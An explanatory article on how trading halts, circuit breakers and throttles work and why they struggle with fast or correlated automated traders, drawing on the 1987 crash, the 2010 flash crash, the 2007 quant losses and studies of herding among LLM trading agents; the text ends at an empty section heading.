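# Trading halts and throttles for automated traders that act in milliseconds and respond alike

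## How do automated markets trade, and how can trading be interrupted?

Stock exchanges and other trading venues have rules that stop or slow trading when prices move violently. A halt is a period in which a venue executes no trades, in one security or in the whole market. A short halt is also called a pause. A circuit breaker is a rule that starts a halt automatically when a set condition is met, usually a price move of a given size. On 29 July 2026, for example, South Korea's exchange stopped trading in KOSPI shares for 20 minutes after the KOSPI share index fell more than 8 percent from the previous day's close, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

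The United States adopted its first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, and most other large stock markets later followed, as Vereckey recounts in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Those first rules were written with human traders in mind. Computer programs now place a large share of orders, and they create two difficulties, one of which a rule can handle while failing to handle the other. The programs act within millionths of a second, and many of them may place the same kind of order on the same signal at about the same time (a correlated response).

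### The order book

An electronic venue keeps an order book for each share, which lists the waiting buy and sell orders by price and, at equal prices, by time of arrival. These are limit orders, each with the worst price its owner will accept. A limit order stays in the book until someone trades against it or its owner cancels it. A market order has no price limit and executes at once against the best waiting orders, whatever their prices.

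Suppose a pension fund sends a market order to sell 2,000 shares while the best waiting buy order is at $100.00. The table shows two hypothetical versions of the buy side of the book. The first includes orders from market makers, which are traders that continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices. In the second, the market makers have cancelled their orders.

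| Buy price | Shares wanted, market makers present | Fund sells | Shares wanted, market makers gone | Fund sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 300 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| $99.99 | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| $99.98 | 700 | 700 | 100 | 100 |
| $99.95 | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| $99.90 | 1,500 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| $99.50 | 800 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| $98.00 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,000 | 800 |

With market makers present, the last of the 2,000 shares sells at $99.95, a drop of five cents. Without them, the same order pushes the price down to $98.00, a drop forty times as large. The first book has more liquidity, which is how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much.

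Several sellers can do the same damage to a full book. The first version holds buy orders for 6,000 shares, so three funds that each sell 2,000 at the same moment will use up all of them and take the price to $98.00, even though no market maker has left. The result is much the same whether the three orders arrive within a microsecond or a minute, unless new buyers arrive in between.

Market makers lose money when they buy from someone who knows more than they do, and they protect themselves by offering worse prices, as Subrahmanyam explains in *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the British government. A sudden fall in prices strongly suggests that someone does know more, which gives market makers a reason to leave the market at a bad time.

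The trading described so far is continuous, meaning that the venue matches each order as it arrives. The alternative is a call auction, which collects orders over a period and executes them together at one price. Suppose that over five minutes buyers offer to buy 600 shares at up to $100.00, another 700 at up to $99.90 and another 900 at up to $99.80, while the fund still wants to sell its 2,000 at any price. At $100.00 it could sell only 600 shares, and at $99.90 only 1,300. At $99.80 it can sell all 2,000, so the venue executes every trade at that price. A trader gains almost nothing by sending an order a microsecond before a rival. Exchanges commonly open and close the day with call auctions, and they often use one to restart trading after a halt.

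### How long a reaction takes

Latency is the delay between an event and a trader's or a control's response to it. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to press a button after seeing a light, and much longer to read a headline and decide what it means for a share price. High-frequency traders are firms whose profits depend on reacting before others do, and they react far faster than a person can.

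Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports that the cables and switches alone in the German exchange operator's system impose a minimum delay of 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) between sending out market data and receiving an order in response. For the most active products, about ten firms respond in under 2,830 nanoseconds, less than 43 nanoseconds above the minimum. At that pace, a firm could react about 88,000 times in the quarter of a second a person takes to react once. Some firms start sending their reply before they have read the whole incoming message. If the rest of the message doesn't interest them, they redirect the half-sent reply to an address where the exchange discards it.

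The exchange's matching engine, the computer that pairs buy orders with sell orders, is also fast. An order typically takes about 12 microseconds (millionths of a second) to get from the exchange's network card to the engine. In a burst, though, orders can arrive faster than the roughly 300 per millisecond that the engine typically handles. A queue then forms, and market makers' cancellations have to wait in it too. Deutsche Börse considers this a risk for its customers, because withdrawing an order takes longest when traders most want to do it.

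Global Trading's *The need for speed* analysed 2.3 billion orders for futures on the DAX, the main German stock index, and found that the proportion modified within one millisecond rose from 11 percent in 2019 to over 17 percent in 2024. Not every automated trader works this fast, so the important measure for each program is its decision cycle, the time it takes to read a signal, decide and send an order.

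### Four ways to interrupt, and three places to do it

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically. Exchange officials can also halt trading in a share at their discretion, for instance when the company is about to publish important news or when there are far more buy orders than sell orders, or the reverse.

A price band prohibits trades outside a range around a reference price, often a recent average, but lets trading continue inside it. Subrahmanyam notes that such limits are most common on derivatives markets, though individual American shares now have bands too.

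A throttle slows, delays or limits orders without stopping trading. Deutsche Börse, for example, limits each connection to its system to 50, 150 or 250 messages a second. The system rejects any messages above the limit, and it cuts off a connection of the fastest type after more than 750 rejections in a row. The exchange uses the limit to protect its machinery from a customer's malfunctioning program. The pension fund's order for 2,000 shares would pass as a single message, because the limit applies to the number of messages, however large the order.

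A kill switch acts on one trader. It cancels that trader's open orders and blocks new ones, while everyone else carries on.

An order usually passes through the trading firm that creates it, the broker that gives the firm access to the market, and the venue, and each of them can apply such controls. The venue applies halts and price bands, because these have to bind everyone who trades there. Any of the three can apply throttles and kill switches. Firms and brokers also rely on pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can reject an order before it reaches the market, for example because it is implausibly large.

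Where trading is interrupted matters because firms, brokers and venues know different things. A firm can catch its own faulty program before it sends any orders, but cannot know that fifty other firms are about to sell on the same signal. A broker knows about its own customers. A venue has every order in its own book and can detect many firms selling at once, but only after their orders arrive, and it may know little about what those firms are doing on other venues.

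### October 1987 and the Brady report

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. On the worst day of the 1929 crash it fell 12.8 percent. President Reagan gave the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, led by Nicholas Brady, 60 days to find out what had happened and propose remedies. Its report (1988) became known as the Brady report.

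The decline began with news of a large trade deficit, which pushed up interest rates, and a tax proposal that hurt the shares of takeover candidates. The task force put much of the blame for the rout that followed on a few institutions that used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits a fund's losses by selling more as the market falls. Falling prices triggered these sales mechanically, and the insurers accepted whatever price the market offered. On 19 October three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold index futures (contracts on the future level of a share index) equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Other traders guessed that the insurers would have to sell more and sold ahead of them. Over four trading days only 3 percent of American shares changed hands, yet the value of all shares dropped by about $1 trillion.

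Like the three funds in the example above, each insurer had planned on enough liquidity for its own sales. The Brady report called this an "illusion of liquidity", which ended when "everyone showed up on the same side of the market at once". The crash of 1987 unfolded over hours and days, and it is a very clear case of similar responses doing damage without trading in microseconds.

Trading broke down in places even without a rule to stop it. The New York Stock Exchange's order-routing system clogged, telephone lines jammed, exchanges halted individual shares, options and futures as they saw fit, and some market makers stopped responding. The report based its main argument for circuit breakers on these failures, reasoning that some part of a market will stop working under massive one-sided selling, and that a halt everyone has planned for does less harm than an accidental one. A decade later,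 a staff report on circuit breakers from the US financial regulators' Working Group gave the same reason.

According to the report, firms could also use a halt to settle their debts to each other and establish that everyone was solvent. Traders could weigh the news, and exchanges could publish the imbalance of orders to attract buyers who thought the shares cheap. Subrahmanyam describes the role of margin, the collateral that a trader who has borrowed must keep with a broker. When prices fall, the broker asks for more, and if the trader cannot find the money in time, the broker may sell the trader's holdings, which lowers prices again. A halt gives the trader longer to raise the cash. The Brady report suggested that halts might also help in calm times, because a fund that knows the market may close has less reason to rely on a strategy that requires it to sell huge amounts in an afternoon.

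Most of this is work for people, who have to read, telephone and arrange credit. The time is valuable only if someone can use it.

The report conceded that halts can lock investors in and disrupt hedging. In 1989 the economist Eugene Fama went further, arguing that if prices fall because investors have good reason to think companies are worth less, limits on price moves only postpone the correct price. Subrahmanyam, who relays the argument, is sympathetic to it. Whether a halt helps depends on why the price is falling. It can bring in buyers who are merely late, but it mostly causes delay when buyers have looked at the news and do not want the shares. A rule based only on the size of the fall treats both cases the same.

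### The American market-wide rule

The first rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved in October 1988, stopped share trading for one hour after a 250-point fall in the Dow and two hours after a 400-point fall. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had said he hoped never to see it used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*.

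Setting the thresholds in points worked poorly because a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage fall as the Dow rose. A fall of 250 points would have been about 11 percent of the Dow's level just before the 1987 crash. When the rule first stopped the market, on 27 October 1997, the lower threshold was 350 points, a fall of only 4.5 percent. Trading resumed after half an hour, prices fell to the second threshold, and the market closed early. The SEC's *Trading Analysis* of that day found little evidence of the kind of liquidity shortage that would have justified a halt. Regulators then switched to percentages, with the lowest level at 10 percent. They reduced the levels in 2012, two years after a sudden crash of 9 percent had failed to trigger a halt. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made permanent the 2012 version,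 which uses the S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies.

| Level | Fall from the previous day's close | Between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 2 | 13% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 3 | 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

If the index closed at 7,000 yesterday, the three levels today are 6,510, 6,090 and 5,600. Only falls trigger a halt. Levels 1 and 2 can each take effect only once a day, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). After a halt at 6,510, the index can therefore recover and fall below 6,510 again without triggering another halt, and the next halt comes at 6,090. Level 1 took effect on four days in March 2020. Vereckey reports no use of Levels 2 and 3.

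During a halt, trading stops, but traders can still enter, change and cancel many kinds of order on the exchange where a company has its main listing. These orders go into a call auction that reopens the share. On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a designated market maker runs the auction, normally by computer. If conditions call for human judgement, the market maker runs it by hand, and the share may stay halted for longer than 15 minutes. Options exchanges also stop trading, and NYSE cancels any options trade made during the halt.

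The hours in the table are for the current trading day, which is about to get longer. The exchange operator Cboe has asked the SEC for permission to trade shares from Sunday evening to Friday evening, with a one-hour break on weekday evenings, and planned to begin in December 2026, according to *Expanding Market Access* (Sung, 2026). *Extended Trading Hours*, by the American securities industry's trade association SIFMA, lists circuit breakers and halts among the questions the industry still has to settle before markets run through the night.

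## Why do controls built for people fail when traders act in milliseconds?

Every control on trading is a loop in which a person or program measures what is happening, decides whether to step in, acts, and confirms that the action worked. Orders keep arriving until the action takes effect, so the damage a control fails to prevent depends on how long the steps take in total and how fast orders arrive.

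### Adding up the delays

Suppose a faulty program starts sending 1,000 orders a second, and a supervisor at the trading firm needs 10 seconds to stop it. The table divides those 10 seconds among the steps and compares them with an automatic rule. The times are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Step | Supervisor | Orders sent | Automatic rule | Orders sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
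| Measure (notice the unusual flow) | 2 seconds | 2,000 | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Decide (faulty program or busy market?) | 6 seconds | 6,000 | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Act (block the program) | 2 seconds | 2,000 | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Total until the orders stop | 10 seconds | 10,000 | 3 milliseconds | 3 |
| Confirm (check that the block worked) | 5 seconds | 5,000 more if it failed | 1 millisecond | 1 more if it failed |

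If each order is for 100 shares at $50, the supervisor lets through $50 million of orders, while the rule lets through $15,000. If the block fails, the supervisor finds out only after 15,000 orders and has to start again.

Ten seconds is quick for a person. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, cite research in which a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. They add that in many activities people need at least about one second to notice such a cue and physically respond. Even a supervisor who only had to watch for one signal and press one button would therefore let about 1,000 orders through. Better screens and training can shorten the measuring and acting steps, but deciding usually takes longest because someone has to work out what has gone wrong. At the American broker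 Knight Capital in 2012, a faulty program ran for about 45 minutes before staff stopped it.

An automatic rule can be slow too. If it counts orders over a second, it may need that second to detect the fault, and by then 1,000 orders have gone out. Counting over 10 milliseconds cuts the number to about ten, but ordinary bursts of activity will then set off the rule more often. Responding to the fault can also take longer when cancellations queue at a congested exchange.

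This arithmetic covers one faulty program. Thousands of traders took part in the crash of 6 May 2010, and most of their programs worked as designed.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling that day over fears about European government debt, and at 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5 percent. Within 20 minutes it was down about 9 percent, but by shortly after 3 p.m. it had regained most of the loss. The episode became known as the flash crash.

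The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades only on the electronic system of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract was then worth about $55,000. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, investigated it jointly and released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives their main figures.

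At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which press reports identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth $4.1 billion to protect against a further fall in the shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size, made partly by hand, had taken the company five hours.

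Tying sales to volume makes sense if heavy trading means that many people want to buy, but volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. Suppose traders exchange 50,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 4,500 in the next. If high-frequency traders then start passing contracts among themselves and volume doubles to 100,000, the program sells 9,000, although no new buyer has arrived.

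High-frequency traders first bought from the fund, building a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 of these while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total, more than a third of all volume. The fund's program sold faster as volume rose, and the price fell about 3 percent.

Buyers were leaving at the same time. The value of waiting orders to buy E-minis fell from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon, and to $58 million, or about 1,050 contracts, by 2:45:28 p.m. In the 15 seconds before that, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holding, which the regulators' staff called a "hot potato" effect. The price fell another 1.7 percent in those 15 seconds, in which a supervisor with the 10-second loop in the table would have had time for one decision.

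At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic CME control called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. CME had designed it to deal with stop orders, which turn into orders to sell once the price falls to a set level. In a thin order book, one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, starting a cascade. Stop Logic pauses trading when such a cascade would carry the price outside a permitted range, according to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017). For the E-mini, the range was six index points in either direction, a little over half a percent. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and a call auction then restarted trading.

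E-mini prices steadied at 2:45:33 p.m., then rose almost to their level before the fall by 3:08 p.m. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures turned, some to one cent. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 p.m. It sold about 35,000 contracts as prices fell and about 40,000 as they rose.

Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which worked quickly, but staff then had to decide whether to resume. They had to judge whether the prices were real or a data error, how much the firm had lost, and whether exchanges would later cancel some of the day's trades. A number of them feared that a catastrophe had happened somewhere and they hadn't yet heard of it. Some switched to trading by hand and could manage only a few securities. Making these decisions was the main human bottleneck that day. The steep part of the fall lasted about four and a half minutes, so staff had ample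 time to press a button but very little to settle such questions.

### Why the market-wide rule did not start

The Dow fell by almost 9 percent, short of the 10 percent fall needed to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker, as Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) note in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. A slightly deeper fall would not have triggered it either, because under the rule at the time the 10 percent threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m.

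The rule was poorly suited to this kind of event at any hour. It compared the Dow with a level fixed in advance and ignored speed, so a 5 percent fall in four and a half minutes counted the same as one spread over a day. If the crash had come at noon and gone a little further, the rule would have closed the market for an hour over a fall that mostly reversed in about 20 minutes.

### What the audit trail shows

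Kirilenko and his co-authors used audit-trail data from the CFTC, which identify the account on each side of every E-mini trade, to sort more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They counted an account as an intermediary if it had bought and sold throughout the three days before the crash while holding only small positions. They called the 16 busiest intermediaries high-frequency traders and the others market makers.

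The fund wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, but the 16 high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 between them, and the two groups together never held more than 6,000. Between 2:32 p.m. and the pause, investors who were building up or running down large positions sold, as a group, about 34,000 more contracts than they bought. Most of the excess went to traders who could buy futures while selling shares or funds, and their selling spread the fall to the stock market.

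The high-frequency traders also behaved much as usual. On the three ordinary days, they made 34 percent of the purchases that took the best waiting sell order, but 58 percent of those in the last 100 contracts before the price rose. They were good at taking the last orders at a price before it changed, whether it rose or fell. Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in the relationship between these traders' holdings and the price as the market fell on 6 May, but the relationship did change for the slower market makers.

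In an earlier draft of the same study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The two findings are compatible because selling just ahead of small price falls does little harm when plenty of buyers are waiting, but much more when almost none are left. This makes it hard to design a control, since one that catches traders behaving unusually would have caught none of these 16.

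The data contain only completed trades, with times to the nearest second, so they cannot show who was cancelling buy orders. The study also does not independently support the official account of the futures market, because the regulators' staff had drawn on an early version of the study.

### The dispute over causes

Before the pause, the fund sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts, roughly the whole excess of 34,000 that other traders had to absorb, though other investors might have traded differently if the fund had stayed away. The day after the official report, the exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), replied that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the E-minis traded that day and less than 9 percent of those traded while the program ran. The excess is a better comparison than total volume, which the fund's program had wrongly relied on, because volume counts a contract again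 each time someone passes it on.

The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained the fund's own trading data and found that half of its sell orders were market orders. This greatly weakens the argument by Nanex, a market-data company, that the fund's program never pushed the price down because it only posted offers and waited for buyers. Nanex also pointed out, correctly, that most of the sales came after the low, but the 35,000 contracts sold before it were still several times what the intermediaries were willing to hold.

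In 2015 the American government accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the 2010 flash crash by spoofing, which means misleading others about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao's program typically placed sell orders for 2,400 E-minis a few price levels above the market, which made it look as if more people wanted to sell than really did.

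Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested this in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*. They used message-level data, which record every order, change and cancellation to the millisecond, to measure how order-book imbalances on 34 days related to price changes over the next five seconds. They estimated that 2,400 extra sell orders at those levels lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), whereas the market fell by about 500 basis points. Even this effect was statistically significant only when the sample included 6 May itself.

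An average over 34 days may understate the orders' effect in a market that was short of buyers, and Aldrich and his co-authors accept that some program may have reacted badly to the orders. Still, the gap is a factor of about 37,000. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud later in 2016. His plea establishes that the orders were illegal, but it is weak evidence that they caused the crash.

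Other explanations of the crash concern the measuring step of the loop. Nanex blamed delays in the New York Stock Exchange's price feed and a flood of quotes that overloaded it. The regulators' staff did not think late data were the main cause, though they accepted that doubts about data can make traders withdraw. Aldrich and colleagues found a different delay, in reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500. It began at about the time the crash started and grew to 90 seconds. This delay may have frightened traders away or may have been only a by-product of frantic trading. Either way, a person or program relying on those reports would have started deciding up to 90 seconds late.

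The large sale is the best-supported trigger. Aldrich and his co-authors reached that view with more detailed data than the regulators' staff had published, and it fits the audit trail, which shows how little the intermediaries would hold. But the sale did so much damage only because buyers had been leaving the market for hours. Lee, Cheng and Koh, in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"*, found no direct link to high-frequency trading as such. They blamed strategies that responded to the same information in similar ways, and safety rules that took effect at different times in different markets.

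### Did the pause cause the recovery?

The E-mini stopped falling when trading paused. The regulators' staff concluded that the five-second pause had eased the pressure to sell and brought in buyers, and they cited the episode as evidence that a pause can give traders time to reassess and programs time to reset.

The pause may have worked because it stopped high-frequency traders from passing contracts around, and the auction matched all the waiting sellers at once with whatever buyers there were. It cannot have worked in the way the Brady report had in mind, since nobody can arrange credit or weigh the news in five seconds. But five seconds is a long time for programs. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange began responding to a price change in Chicago after seven or eight milliseconds, so the pause was long enough for more than 600 such responses in a row.

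The same data also give reasons to doubt that the pause alone produced the recovery. When the delay in the SPY reports reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. The labeling began so close to the pause that their effects are hard to separate. The pause also failed to restore normal trading between the two markets. Nasdaq's orders responded to Chicago prices until 2:45:28 p.m., then showed no measurable response until about 2:55. Aldrich and his co-authors leave open the possibility that the pause was necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

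The pause probably helped, because it interrupted the trading that was driving the price down while the order book was nearly empty. But this is only one crash, and there is no similar crash without a pause to compare it to. Prices that fall very fast also often recover on their own.

### Price spikes that last less than 1.5 seconds

Much smaller crashes happen regularly in single shares. Johnson and colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8 percent in under 1.5 seconds, made up of at least ten price changes, all in the same direction. They found 18,520 crashes and upward spikes. Some were over in 25 milliseconds, before a person could have noticed them.

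The sizes of the shortest events followed a different pattern, which began below about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. Johnson and his co-authors interpret this as the point where people drop out and programs trade only with each other. In their model, each trader picks a strategy based on the last few price movements. If traders look back over *m* movements, up or down, there are 2<sup>*m*+1</sup> distinct strategies. A program that must act quickly has to be simple, so they assume that *m* is small. With *m* = 3 there are 16 strategies, so 100 traders will crowd together at about six per strategy. If *m* is 9, there are 1,024, and few traders will share one.

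Price swings grow faster with the number of traders when the market is crowded, meaning that traders outnumber strategies. The swings then grow in proportion to the number of traders, so four times as many traders make them four times as large. When strategies outnumber traders, the swings grow roughly with the square root of the number of traders, and the same increase only about doubles them. The model reproduces the pattern in the data, but Johnson and his co-authors had no information on who was trading, and the model's result depends heavily on the assumption about fast programs.

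Critics explain these events more simply, as one large order running through a thin order book. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 of them from four very volatile months and attributed 68 percent to intermarket sweep orders. Such an order executes immediately on one exchange, even if better prices are available elsewhere. In one case, on 7 October 2008, 58 trades, all but the first marked as sweeps, lowered the price of Goldman Sachs shares by 1.6 percent in less than 400 milliseconds. The price then returned to its earlier level.

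Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, which studied 5,529 events in 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60 percent of them, a single market order moved the best price by at least half a percent, and in more than 40 percent, one order produced the entire 0.8 percent move. A person could have sent any of those orders. But the data recorded times only to the second, and the researchers had to space the trades within each second evenly, so it is hard to tell one large order from a rapid series of small ones.

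Newer data with much finer timing point to thin order books. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 heavily traded American shares in each of two years and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Almost a third of the 2021 events were in one share, American Airlines, on a single day of frenzied buying in January. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event began, and the largest price jumps occurred with little trading. The researchers infer that traders had cancelled their waiting orders, so an ordinary market order then moved the price sharply. They could not observe the cancellations directly because they lacked the full order book, but they think it matters little whether people or programs made them.

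These studies are also relevant to the five-second pause, because they show that prices can rebound without one. Braun and his co-authors found that about a quarter of the events had almost fully reversed after a single trade, while about 30 percent had recovered less than a fifth of the move after many trades. These were small events in single shares, so they are an imperfect guide to a crash of the whole market.

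If one order can cause the whole price move, a halt triggered by the fall comes too late, even if it acts within a microsecond, because the damaging trades have already happened. The exchange has to check the order before executing it, as it does with a price band or CME's Stop Logic. The same is true of a person's order, since the exchange executes it as quickly as a program's.

Braun and colleagues found that at 10:35:01 a.m. on 10 December 2008, eight crashes took place within one second in the shares of six energy companies, on several exchanges. No single order could have caused all eight. Either one trader sold shares in all six companies at the same moment, or several traders responded to the same signal, and the data are not enough to tell which.

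## What changes when many traders respond in the same way at once?

If several traders caused the eight crashes of 10 December 2008, each may have sent an ordinary order that no check on a single firm would have stopped. The damage would then have come from the orders arriving together. The crash of 1987 showed that traders do not have to be fast for this to happen.

An LLM agent is a trading program that makes its decisions with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It is very slow by an exchange's standards. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) had to run its simulated stock market in rounds because the models answered too slowly for real-time trading. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) measured a decision cycle of 240 seconds for one published design, about 85 million times as long as the fastest firms on the German exchange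 need.

Suppose 400 of these agents hold 300 shares each and all sell after the same headline. Each agent makes its next decision at some point in the following four minutes, so 120,000 shares come up for sale in that time, or 500 a second on average. At that rate, an order book with buy orders for 6,000 shares would run out of buy orders in 12 seconds unless new buyers arrived.

Fast traders can respond differently from one another. During the flash crash of 2010, the 16 high-frequency traders traded contracts among themselves, so some must have been buying while others were selling.

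### The quantitative funds of August 2007

The best-known case from before LLMs unfolded over days. Quantitative equity funds use computer models to rank shares, for instance by how cheap they are relative to figures in the company's accounts. The funds buy the shares at the top of the ranking and short those at the bottom, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Funds with similar data and rankings end up owning and shorting many of the same shares.

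In the week of 6 August 2007, several prominent funds of this kind, including ones run by Goldman Sachs and Renaissance Technologies, lost between 5 and more than 30 percent, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that one or more large portfolios had to close their positions quickly, possibly because a lender had demanded more collateral, by selling the shares they owned and buying back the ones they had shorted. This lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of shares those funds had shorted, so they lost money on both. Some of them then had to close positions too, which caused further losses for the rest.

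A follow-up paper with data on individual trades, also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, dates two such sell-offs, one from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and the other from the opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. Market makers seem to have begun pulling back on 8 August. In the researchers' simulation, a simple market-making strategy lost money that week but was profitable before and after. The evidence is indirect, because Khandani and Lo had to use simulated portfolios and market prices to infer what the funds did.

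An event like this is unlikely to trigger a market-wide circuit breaker. A fund that closes $1 billion of holdings and $1 billion of short positions sells and buys equal amounts, so a share index may hardly move while every similar fund loses heavily.

### Where similarity comes from

The funds of 2007 responded alike because they shared methods and holdings and were under pressure to cut their losses. LLM agents can also share the same model. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that 12 ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family and 14 took in news. Amateurs who build their own agents tend to rely on the few free data sources, so agents with different owners may all get their data from the same feed.

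Some of this overlap is hard to find from outside. The agents in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) had managers from four model families, but those managers delegated their research to sub-agents, and about 85 percent of the recorded sub-agent turns ran on two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Agents can also act alike because they look up the same documents before deciding. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* isolates this cause by giving agents identical market data, preventing them from communicating, and varying only the fraction of retrieved documents they share. As the title indicates, this overlap is enough to produce herding.

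Lopez-Lira found that LLM agents followed the strategy in their prompt even when it lost them money, so different prompts can make the same model buy bargains or follow trends. For the same reason, agents that share a prompt act alike. Wang and Saxena report that Apte's *Do LLM Trading Agents Herd?* (2026), a stress test of a simulated market, found that shared prompts concentrated the agents' actions.

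The way information is presented to automated traders can lead many of them to choose the same asset. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that traded crypto futures and received a short list of the assets that had risen, fallen or traded most. The list of risers included only the top three. Agents picked the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, although there was no real difference between the two in the market.

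Risk limits can make traders act alike even when they disagree about everything else. Two funds may own a share for opposite reasons, but if both have a rule to sell after a 5 percent fall, both will sell. Portfolio insurance led to similar rule-based selling in 1987.

LLM agents have some built-in variety because the same model can give different answers to the same question. But Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that vendors update the models they host. One update can therefore change the behaviour of thousands of agents without any of their owners doing anything.

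### How many independent traders is a crowd worth?

A little algebra shows how much variety a crowd of traders retains. Suppose there are *N* traders, with buy orders counted as positive and sell orders as negative. Part of each trader's order varies from one situation to the next. This part averages zero and has variance *σ*², which measures how widely it varies. The correlation between this part of any two traders' orders is *ρ*, which is 0 if the orders are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

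The variance of the sum of all orders consists of *N* individual variances of *σ*² and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of *ρσ*², one for each ordered pair of traders. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average order:

[*Nσ*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρσ*²] / *N*² = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

As more traders join, (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* shrinks towards zero because individual differences cancel out. But *ρσ*² doesn't depend on the number of traders, so the sum of the two terms can't fall below it.

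The average of *n* independent traders has variance *σ*²/*n*. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for *n* gives the effective number of independent traders:

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

For a very large crowd of traders with correlation *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent traders approaches 1/*ρ*. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports a variance of 0.021 for a single LLM and a floor of 0.010 for a large group of them. The correlation is 0.010/0.021, or about 0.48, so 400 such agents count as about two independent ones.

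| Number of traders | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.10 | *ρ* = 0.48 | *ρ* = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 400 | 9.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Even a correlation of 0.10, which most people would call weak, reduces 400 traders to fewer than ten.

The order book has to absorb the net total of all orders. If a typical order is for 300 shares, 400 independent traders produce a typical imbalance of 300 × √400, or 6,000 shares, because most of the buying and selling cancels out. With a correlation of 0.48 between traders, the typical imbalance is about 83,000 shares, nearly 14 times as large, even though no trader has placed a larger order or acted faster.

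The figure of two for 400 agents is a rough guide. Ross and colleagues checked the formula only on groups of two to eight drawn from their seven models, so 400 is a long extrapolation. They also averaged five answers from each model before comparing them, which removes randomness. Two single orders would probably be less alike than the 0.48 implies, which would make the figure of two too low. But the formula also leaves out an effect that would make the figure too high, because one trader's sale lowers the price and causes the next trader to sell. This chain of sales did the damage in 2007.

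### When agreement helps prices and when it harms them

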